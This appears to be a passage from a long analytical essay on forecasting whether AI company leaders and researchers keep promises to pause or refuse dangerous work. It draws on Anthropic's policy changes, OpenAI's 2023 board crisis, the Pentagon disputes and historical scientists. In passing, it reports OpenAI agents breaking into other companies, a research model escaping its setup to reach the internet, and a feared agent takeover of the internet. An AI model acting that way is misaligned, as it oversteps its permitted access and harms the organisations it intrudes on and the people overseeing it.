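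Outsiders also understood the promise as firmer than some of its designers intended. METR and Karnofsky had written about escape clauses from early on, but Anthropic's own statements encouraged the firmer reading, and so did its employees, if Habryka remembers correctly. People at one company can mean different things by the same promise, so a forecaster who asks a researcher what a policy means may get a sincere answer that the people with the power to change it don't share.

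The main explanation is most likely changed incentives, together with this difference in understanding. Insincerity is possible, but the public record can be explained without it. A change of decision-makers explains little because Amodei was in charge throughout, although Karnofsky's arrival gave the revision a determined advocate.

### How to read other companies' policies

Habryka argued that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought it a good idea, because otherwise they would change the policy. He considered this the most important condition for a pause, though the policy never stated it. Karnofsky, who took the other side of the dispute, said he did not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If they are right, a promise to pause is useful mainly as evidence of what the people who make it want at the time, and a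 forecaster should update the estimate whenever their views or circumstances change.

That view may be slightly too strong. Replacing the RSP took about a year, so a threshold crossed unexpectedly during that year might have caused a pause that the leaders didn't want. Smaller changes were much faster. Version 2.2 came six weeks after version 2.1, and Anthropic made its four later revisions of 2026 within five months of the rewrite. A company that cannot replace its policy in time may still be able to redefine one threshold or narrow one security standard, so a forecaster should read the definitions and footnotes as closely as the promise.

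Policies seem to affect conduct most when they require something difficult that the company can still do without pausing. The ASL-3 filters are one example. Another is Anthropic's February 2026 goal of finding ways around its own filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic chose its goals partly because they were achievable and judged the result itself, so reaching this one is not evidence that it would keep a promise to pause.

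A company may also pause without having promised to. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay nine months after withdrawing its old promise to pause. It made no publicly known pause in the 29 months when that promise applied. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei might extend the delay if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January.

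The safety policy a company publicises may not be the one the law enforces. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements such as California's. A forecaster should therefore check which document contains a company's promise to pause.

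## AI leaders under acute pressure, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic took about a year to replace its promise to pause, and no emergency forced the decision. In three other episodes, AI company leaders had only days or weeks to act on what they had said, under pressure from staff, officials or rivals.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

In June 2023, Sam Altman told a Bloomberg conference that no one person should be trusted with AI. He said he had no shares with extra votes and did not want any. He also said, "The board can fire me," and that he thought this was important.

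The remark accurately described OpenAI's legal structure. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and its duty to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity came before any duty to investors. Anyone who took the remark at face value would have predicted that if the directors lost confidence in Altman, he would leave and somebody else would run OpenAI.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned that day. Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch.

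On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, and more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting for the dismissal, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

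Sutskever gave more detail in October 2025, when he testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Before the dismissal, he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so his vote was not impulsive. But he testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the removal either way. Knowing himself better would not have corrected this error, because it was about how 700 other people would react.

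Their reaction also changed Sutskever's options. On Friday he was choosing between OpenAI with Altman and OpenAI with a different chief executive, but by Monday the alternative to Altman might have been no OpenAI at all. Someone could vote to dismiss Altman on Friday and want him back on Monday without thinking any better of him. Sutskever was also under intense pressure from colleagues, and the public evidence does not show whether that pressure or the change in his options mattered more.

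Toner held out longer. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, she answered, in effect, that letting it collapse would be consistent with the mission. Her answer followed from OpenAI's stated priorities, and she was willing to give it under great pressure. Her stance did not change the outcome, because the board needed employees to keep working and they were unwilling to.

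Altman had never promised to accept a dismissal quietly, so he broke no commitment by fighting it. A forecaster who relied on his remark would have wrongly assumed that a board with the right to dismiss a leader can make the dismissal last. OpenAI's employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and Microsoft's offer made it easy for them to leave. Before predicting that a board will halt training at a company, a forecaster should find out where the company's staff could go and what they would lose by leaving. This also applies when predicting what the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust will do.

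Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is weak evidence of whether he would pause a dangerous project. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Dario Amodei published his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, shortly before his company's dispute with the Pentagon came to a head. In it, he treated mass surveillance of a country's own citizens as a line that democracies must not cross. He thought fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, had legitimate uses in defending democracies, but he called for extreme care. A reader would have expected him to refuse to help with such surveillance but to negotiate over weapons.

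Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon wanted new terms that allowed any lawful use of Claude. On Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday evening to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel the company to comply, or designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage.

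On Thursday, Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept. He held to both limits and argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On Friday, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

OpenAI's leaders faced the same question that week. On Thursday evening, Altman told staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. Readers of that message would have expected OpenAI to reject the terms Anthropic had just rejected. On Friday night, he announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

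Whether this contradicted his message depends on the wording of the contract. It allowed all lawful uses but cited existing laws and policies on surveillance and human control of weapons, and OpenAI kept some technical controls over its models. Anthropic had wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. Altman said the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles, and he asked it to offer every company the same terms. The following Monday he conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. He probably meant what he told staff, but he accepted much weaker protection than they could reasonably have expected.

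Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Other companies may conclude that keeping control over how the military uses their models could count against them.

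Anthropic kept its limits even so, but several things made this easier than pausing would be. The contract was worth at most about 1.4 per cent of the company's annual revenue run rate, then $14 billion, though the designation threatened other business too. Many customers and employees admired the refusal. Amodei also only had to decline new terms, which he could do without anyone's agreement, rather than halt a training run already under way. His refusal is therefore weak evidence that he would stop Anthropic's main business.

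### The slowdown statements of autumn 2026

By September 2026, leaders of several AI companies were saying that the industry might have to slow down. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, reported that OpenAI had already paused reinforcement training, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, on its Astra models for two weeks and put future training plans on hold.

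OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the pause: the July breach and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. According to Harrison Dupré, the framework requires slower development in such a case. An if-then commitment may have helped cause a real pause, even though OpenAI had loosened the framework and was rewriting it again, but the breach alone might have been enough. The pause was short, and Astra was on sale by early September, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* noted.

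On 11 September, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told employees OpenAI could slow down alongside other companies, though some might not agree (Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026)). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published at about the same time, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet. He urged every leading company to act as if the July breach had happened to it.

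Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

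Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards in his reply, and that he too said pacing did not mean stopping. Musk also said he agreed with the essay, as he had with the 2023 pause letter before he announced xAI. Agreeing with an essay requires no action, and OpenAI's lobbying was another reason for caution about Altman's support. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI said that it favoured mandatory national requirements, so it may have objected to state rules more than to audits.

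Someone who relied on these statements would have predicted that Anthropic would admit evaluators and that neither company would slow down on its own. A joint slowdown also looked unlikely, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said "We can't pause," reasoning that China would not. Anthropic did admit evaluators, but each company also slowed down on its own.

OpenAI was the first to pause training, after a research model exploited a mistake in its setup in September and reached part of the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models, cut them off from the internet, and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Altman had spoken of slowing down together with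 other labs, but OpenAI stopped while its rivals continued. The September incident explains most of the difference between what he said and what OpenAI did, because training with known security flaws could have led to another breach like the one in July.

In early November, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should defer training unless they could make an "extremely strong" case for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). Taken literally, this was stricter than anything he had said in September. But each developer would presumably judge whether its own case was strong enough. OpenAI had also restarted its most advanced training a month earlier.

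On 30 November, Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, which is how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

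Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, described several other measures. Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited internal use of one model until it had done more testing. It moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. It also adopted the 14-day wait before using new models in capabilities research. It kept selling its existing models, including two released on 9 November, and continued smaller-scale research.

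### How much a six-week delay delays

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Lifland thinks their model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because research and development continues. Researchers can keep improving their methods on smaller models, so the next big training run may start from a better design. Amodei wrote that this work would make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

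Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because he thinks the leads among American companies are small. He and the AI Futures Project could both be right, since he was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead, while the project was estimating when dangerous AI would arrive. But if Anthropic can make up some of the time through other research, the delay also shortens its lead by less than six weeks, and so is weaker evidence of what its leaders would give up in a crisis.

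The 14-day wait attracted less attention but could matter more. The forecasters estimate that if Anthropic observed it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty. They also assume that Anthropic keeps waiting when it has the most to lose by doing so, though it has so far called the 14-day wait an experiment.

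Readers of a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, disagreed about whether the delay was genuine. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover. Moving more than 100 people is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, because they would otherwise have done work that keeps Anthropic ahead. The evaluators may be able to settle the question if they can see the original training schedule and are free to publish what they find.

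A third reader did not expect Amodei to fake a pause until superintelligence was perhaps a few months away, because faking one now would lose him trust for very little gain. The same reasoning makes the delay less informative about what he would do later. A leader who means to stop in a real emergency would keep small promises now, but so would one who plans to abandon caution at the end, since both benefit from a good reputation. The first leader is therefore probably not much more likely than the second to show restraint when it sacrifices little.

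Anthropic's broader strategy predicted the delay better than its specific commitments did. Amodei has long argued that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices by showing that they are possible, which he calls a race to the top. A leader who believes this has a reason to act first even without an agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the strategy also requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which leads others to race too. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes. If Mowshowitz is right, the strategy predicts small, visible acts of restraint alongside continued racing, which fits what Anthropic did that autumn.

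OpenAI responded within hours. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it absurd for the head of one of the biggest AI companies to voice this worry as if somebody else had to act on it. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI had twice paused training that year. But the essay proposes rules for everyone, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without such rules. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay*, reports that in September the company had also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, citing AI safety concerns. That postponed a chance to raise money, though companies delay share sales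 for many reasons.

### Refusals, promises and the direction of the error

| Statement | What it suggested | What happened | Restraint, compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2023: the board can fire him | A dismissal would last | He was back within five days | Unclear |
| Amodei, January 2026: no domestic mass surveillance, extreme care with autonomous weapons | He would refuse the first and bargain over the second | He refused both | More |
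| Altman, February 2026: OpenAI shares Anthropic's limits | OpenAI would reject a contract for any lawful use | It signed one with added conditions the next day | Less |
| Altman, September 2026: OpenAI could slow down alongside others | It would not pause alone | It paused alone after an incident | More |
| Amodei, September 2026: Anthropic commits alone to evaluators | It would not delay training alone | It admitted evaluators and delayed training | More |

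Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was a better guide to its later conduct than most promises have been. More than eight months later, the company was still defending its limits in court. Amodei accepted the punishment by refusing, so observers did not have to guess whether he would. But a leader who has acted on a decision can still reverse it, as Sutskever did when he changed sides within three days of voting to dismiss Altman.

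The two decisions differed in how much they depended on other people. Anthropic could keep refusing regardless of what others did, while Sutskever's vote could succeed only if hundreds of employees stayed at work. Similarly, political parties that govern alone keep more of their pledges than coalition partners do. When a leader announces a refusal, a forecaster should find out whose cooperation the leader will need to sustain it. A leader can halt a large training run with little active help, but keeping it halted for a year would require staff, investors and suppliers to accept the losses.

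In three of the four clear cases, the company showed more restraint than its leader's statement had suggested, so leaders do not always promise more caution than they deliver. However, two of the three were brief pauses, and both fell far short of the slowdown that Amodei's argument called for in September, when he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A forecaster could have wrongly predicted no unilateral pause but correctly predicted that neither company would give up its competitive position.

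Even if leaders had no tendency towards restraint, at least three of four such errors would run in that direction about 31 per cent of the time. These four are also less informative than four independent cases, because they involve only two companies and two chief executives, and the September pause influenced the debate in which Anthropic announced its delay. The predictions are easy to skew, because anyone reconstructing them now knows how each episode ended. Like other famous cases, the episodes are also subject to selection bias, since nobody has counted the weeks in which a leader quietly approved a risky training run after saying that safety came first, or quietly postponed one.

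None of the episodes tested a leader who believed that a model was dangerous, had a close rival, and could avoid the danger only by permanently giving up the company's position. The Pentagon dispute put the most similar pressure on a leader, but it concerned how a customer could use a finished model. OpenAI's pauses involved dangerous behaviour by its own models, but security fixes allowed it to resume within weeks. These cases can help a forecaster estimate whether Anthropic will refuse a customer or OpenAI will pause after a breach, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a leader will begin a pause with no planned end.

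## What scientists and engineers say they would refuse to do

Researchers at an AI company rarely decide whether to train or release a model, but the company needs them to do the work. They can refuse, resign, speak out or act together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they threatened to follow Altman out of the company. It is harder to judge whether they would do the same to stop a dangerous project, because few of them have faced that choice, though nuclear physicists and molecular biologists have faced similar ones.

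### Los Alamos after the German bomb project ended

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, because they feared that Germany would build one first. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of them. In *Rotblat Account*, he explains that when he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb, he saw no reason to stay at Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

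Even Rotblat did not quit immediately when, in March 1944, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. He kept working, unhappily, because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut to the bomb, according to an account in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009). AI researchers seldom get clear news that a rival has given up, so the same doubt could keep them working for much longer.

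Rotblat's colleagues most often told him they stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right, and they wanted to put off debating the bomb's use until after the first test. Others would put the debate off until Japan was beaten, because the bomb might save American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

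The physicist Richard Feynman said that when Germany was defeated, "not the singlest thought" of reconsidering whether to continue came to his mind, and he called this immoral in an interview transcribed in CosmoLearning's *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (1981). Robert Wilson, who headed the laboratory's research division, said he would like to think that he would have walked away at that point, and could not understand why he hadn't. He recalled that leaving "simply was not in the air", in a passage quoted in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb* (2019).

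Wilson also said he knew of nobody who had left. Rotblat had left months earlier, but the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had forbidden him to discuss his reasons, and the cover story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Secrecy therefore hid the one example that might have made Wilson or Feynman consider whether to leave.

None of these men had promised to leave if Germany gave up, and the war with Japan was a new reason to continue, so their conduct is weak evidence about how scientists treat promises. It is better evidence that people can keep working on a project after their reason for joining has gone. An AI researcher who says "I'm here because someone less careful would otherwise get there first" has not said what they would do if that stopped being true.

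Some scientists stayed on the bomb project and objected. The chemist Glenn Seaborg recalls in Academy of Achievement's *Glenn Seaborg* that he served on a committee in Chicago, under James Franck, that considered whether to use the bomb on Japan. Its report urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited place first. Neither the report nor Rotblat's resignation prevented the bombing of Hiroshima.

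Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would refuse to work on such a weapon again in a similar situation. Many people who have never had to make that choice are surer of what they would do, which is one more reason not to assume that a confident answer is reliable.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He shelved that step after colleagues warned him of the danger. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to join them in postponing experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would link DNA from animal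 viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria.

No breach of the moratorium is known. In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety precautions that depended on the risk, but to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. James Watson, who had signed the letter about seven months earlier, had changed his mind and argued at the meeting for lifting the restrictions.

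| | Leaving Los Alamos, 1944–45 | DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Refusing work at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the scientist | Possible damage to a career | A delay to some experiments | Possibly a job, shares and influence |
| Rivals | Germany had given up | Other laboratories paused too | Other companies may continue |
| Would outsiders notice a breach? | No, the work was secret | Yes, once someone published results | Often not |
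| Duration | Permanent | About seven months for most work | Unknown |

Competition from rivals explains less of the difference between the Los Alamos scientists and the biologists than one might expect. By 1945 nobody else was close to a bomb, and it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make one, yet few people at Los Alamos questioned the work, according to CERN Courier. The biologists gave up much less by pausing, since they could do other research in the meantime. They also had little to gain by cheating, because an experiment would do little for their careers until they published it, and publishing it would have exposed the breach. An AI company can profit from a model without revealing how the model was trained.

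The physicists' choice was also harder because they would have had to abandon a nearly finished project, while the biologists only had to refrain from starting something. Halting a training run is likewise harder than not starting one.

Competition later made restraint harder for the biologists. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing others to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the US National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The researchers said they had thought it was approved. They destroyed the copies and repeated the work with a certified carrier, so the rules still had some force. But the episode suggests that the original moratorium was easier to keep partly because it ended before the race became intense.

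### What AI employees asked for in July 2026

A week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies, employees of AI labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories warn that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results, and they ask the US government to support international work on technical tools and rules for controlling the speed of that research. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes the full text and reports 1,224 signatories as of the day after the statement was published.

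The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy specialist who had spoken to many of them as saying that they "don't want a pause". They also did not promise to refuse work or resign, whether or not governments built the tools, so someone who signed in July could help train a more powerful model in August without breaking any commitment.

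Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Amodei signed it, so their employees risked little by signing. Nearly a quarter of the people on an early list (267 of 1,134) still withheld their names from the public, according to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may have feared consequences at work, though others may just have wanted to avoid attention.

Mowshowitz also reproduces estimates of the share of each company's employees who had signed by the evening of 28 July.

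| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, and a missing signature doesn't mean someone opposed the statement. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and many employees had less than a day to see it. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic. Their views could affect a training run much more than those of a hundred sales staff.

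Seventy people on the early list added comments, which show how differently they understood the request. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that "we can't do this unless everyone does". Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Grace Atwood of Anthropic said that slowing down meant moving effort into safety research, not reducing the pace of development. People who supported the same statement could still disagree about whether a particular pause met their conditions.

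Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, described building AI smarter than people without knowing how to control it as "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". She wrote this while working at a company that is trying to build such AI. She may well think, without contradicting herself, that Anthropic makes the outcome less bad. So a forecaster can't assume that an employee who strongly fears AI will stop helping to build it.

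### Google's Pentagon contract

The dispute over Google's work for the Pentagon was a harder test of AI employees' statements. In February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, began campaigning to stop Google from accepting similar ones. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, within a day or two. In April, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified AI contracts.

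Google signed a deal that month. Turner left on 9 June without another job, as he explains in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026). He knew of only one other person who left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Even if both men had signed the April letter, they would be about 1 in 300 of its signatories. This suggests that signing a protest is a poor predictor of resigning, although others may have left quietly. The letter did not threaten resignations, so the low figure doesn't show that the signatories who stayed broke their word.

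Turner's earlier conduct was a better guide to whether he would resign than a signature was. According to his longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he had posted criticism in an internal channel, messaged senior executives directly, and used vacation days to write a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. He had also begun to consider leaving in February, when he realised that Google would probably sign. A forecaster who knew this would have put his chance of resigning far above the average signatory's.

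Turner also predicted Google's decision better than its managers did. In March, senior managers assured him that the leadership cared about the issue and would not accept such a deal. He disagreed in a memo, citing Google's government business, its legal exposure, its vaguer AI principles and earlier cases in which it had complied with less at stake. The managers knew the leaders better than he did, but he was right to give more weight to the company's incentives and record.

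Whether Dean kept his commitment is harder to judge. In 2018 he signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2026 he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which by Turner's account made him the only Google executive to act publicly. Turner believes the pledge required Dean to leave once Google gave up its right to restrict military uses, and guesses that Dean never threatened to. But selling a general-purpose model is arguably different from supporting autonomous weapons, especially since Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review.

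Dean left in August to found a start-up. He told the New York Times that he would have more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries outside a public company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner credits him with honouring the pledge, but no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. He might have left then even if he hadn't signed the pledge, so counting his departure as a kept promise would be too generous.

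People without a job or shares at stake can also fall silent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. Turner writes that at a Paris conference in February, Russell agreed to seek a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion, if time allowed. The audience backed the idea almost unanimously in a show of hands, and the organisers promised to poll members, but neither the poll nor the statement appeared. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason, though he had only one side of the story.

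Resignations at OpenAI show how much a researcher may have to give up. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth nearly $2 million. OpenAI later dropped that condition, and he kept the shares. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had lost out to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so he acted on his principles without giving up a senior job in the field.

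### Publishing red lines in advance

Some critics want AI researchers to publish their red lines, meaning the company actions that would make them leave. A blogger, lovkush, describes suggesting this to an Anthropic researcher at a party. The researcher expected people to copy and paste a meaningless statement. Lovkush then proposed that employees announce every six months that they had reflected on the risks and decided to stay or leave, reasoning that few people would say this without having done it. They then discussed having a private conversation every six months instead, which the researcher found hard to object to but did not agree to.

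Feynman's experience is the best argument for such a review. He had a reason for building the bomb but no occasion to ask whether it still applied, and a scheduled review would have given him one. Public statements might also help with the problem Wilson described, because researchers who privately think their company has gone too far would learn that others agree.

Researchers can act together more easily when they know what their colleagues would refuse to do. Turner worried that if several senior people threatened to leave Google together, the company could offer some of them retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million, and the rest would give up because nobody knew how committed the others were. He therefore based his plan on Dean alone. If a dozen essential researchers had already published the same red line, each would have more reason to expect the others to act on it, and would be more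 embarrassed to accept a bonus.

But people can reinterpret a red line when they have to act on it. Dean said what he would not support, without saying what he would do if his employer supported it. A pledge such as "I will resign if Google supplies a model to the military without a binding ban on autonomous weapons" would have been much easier to check in April. People can evade even a pledge this precise, since a company can accept a ban with a loophole, and an employee who wants to stay can decide that the ban is good enough.

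Colleagues and money also make it harder for employees to leave, and publishing a red line doesn't remove either pressure. It could even reduce an employee's influence, if managers use it to decide whom to keep away from sensitive projects. An employee who foresees this may publish a line that the company is unlikely ever to cross.

Another objection is that people who leave can no longer influence the company from inside. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind when it signed the Pentagon deal, has said he wants a seat at the table to help decide safety questions. Turner answers that this seat produced no binding restriction in the deal. But employees who stayed did have some effect. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because its researchers had signed the brief supporting Anthropic and partly because staff protests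 had led the company to drop a military contract in 2018. The 2018 protesters got what they demanded, but that was before the government had shown that it would punish an AI company for refusing.

People who leave can gain a different kind of influence. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and he and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. That work was valuable, but it took decades, and a researcher who wants to stop a training run next month can't count on gaining similar influence in time.

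### Who remains when the decision comes

Resignations also change the share of a company's staff who would refuse dangerous work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers would refuse to work on a dangerous model. A perfectly accurate survey would put the share at 20 per cent. Over the next two years, half of the 200 resign over smaller disputes, while only 50 of the other 800 leave. When the dangerous model arrives, 100 of the remaining 850 would refuse, or 12 per cent. If the company fills the 150 vacancies and one in 20 of the new hires would refuse, the share falls to about 11 per cent.

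The survey in this example misleads, even though nobody changed their mind or broke a promise, because the people most willing to refuse are also the most likely to have left already. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a cautious researcher moves from a training team to a safety team. A forecaster should therefore check who is still working on the model, since the people who signed an old petition may have left.

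Only departures connected with caution have this effect. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026 and John Jumper left it for Anthropic the same month. Neither move was a protest. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) attributes discontent at Google to delayed models as well as the fight over defence contracts. Counting everyone who left as a dissenter would greatly exaggerate the loss of restraint.

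Cautious people who leave one company may also make the company they join more cautious. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Leike followed them. This may be one reason Anthropic's staff signed the July statement at three times the rate of OpenAI's, though it must have helped that Anthropic's chief executive signed it too. If so, staff resistance has become more likely at Anthropic and less likely at OpenAI, and an industry-wide average would be inaccurate for both companies.

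The number of people a company needs is also falling. In his comment on the statement, Joseph wrote that AI models do more of Anthropic's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. In 2023, OpenAI could not function without most of its staff, but a company whose AI does most of the research could lose hundreds of objectors and carry on, as long as a few people with access to the computers were willing to stay.

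## How to turn a statement into a forecast

Suppose the head of an AI company says in an interview that the company would pause if its models became dangerous. A forecaster can turn that remark into a probability in six steps:

1. Restate it as an event that a stranger could check, with a date.
2. Choose a base rate, which is how often such an event has happened in comparable cases.
3. List who will decide and what each of them would gain or lose, and move the estimate accordingly.
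4. Adjust for the statement.
5. Adjust for what the leader did when restraint was about as costly.
6. Write down in advance what would change the estimate.

The statement comes fourth because people who base their first guess on good intentions tend to adjust it too little, as the Cornell students did when they predicted that they would buy daffodils.

### The event and the base rate

"We would pause if it became dangerous" has no date, and both "pause" and "dangerous" can mean many things. Others could check a forecast that, before 1 January 2029, the company will stop all training runs above a stated size for at least 90 days and give safety as its reason, with no law or agreement requiring the pause.

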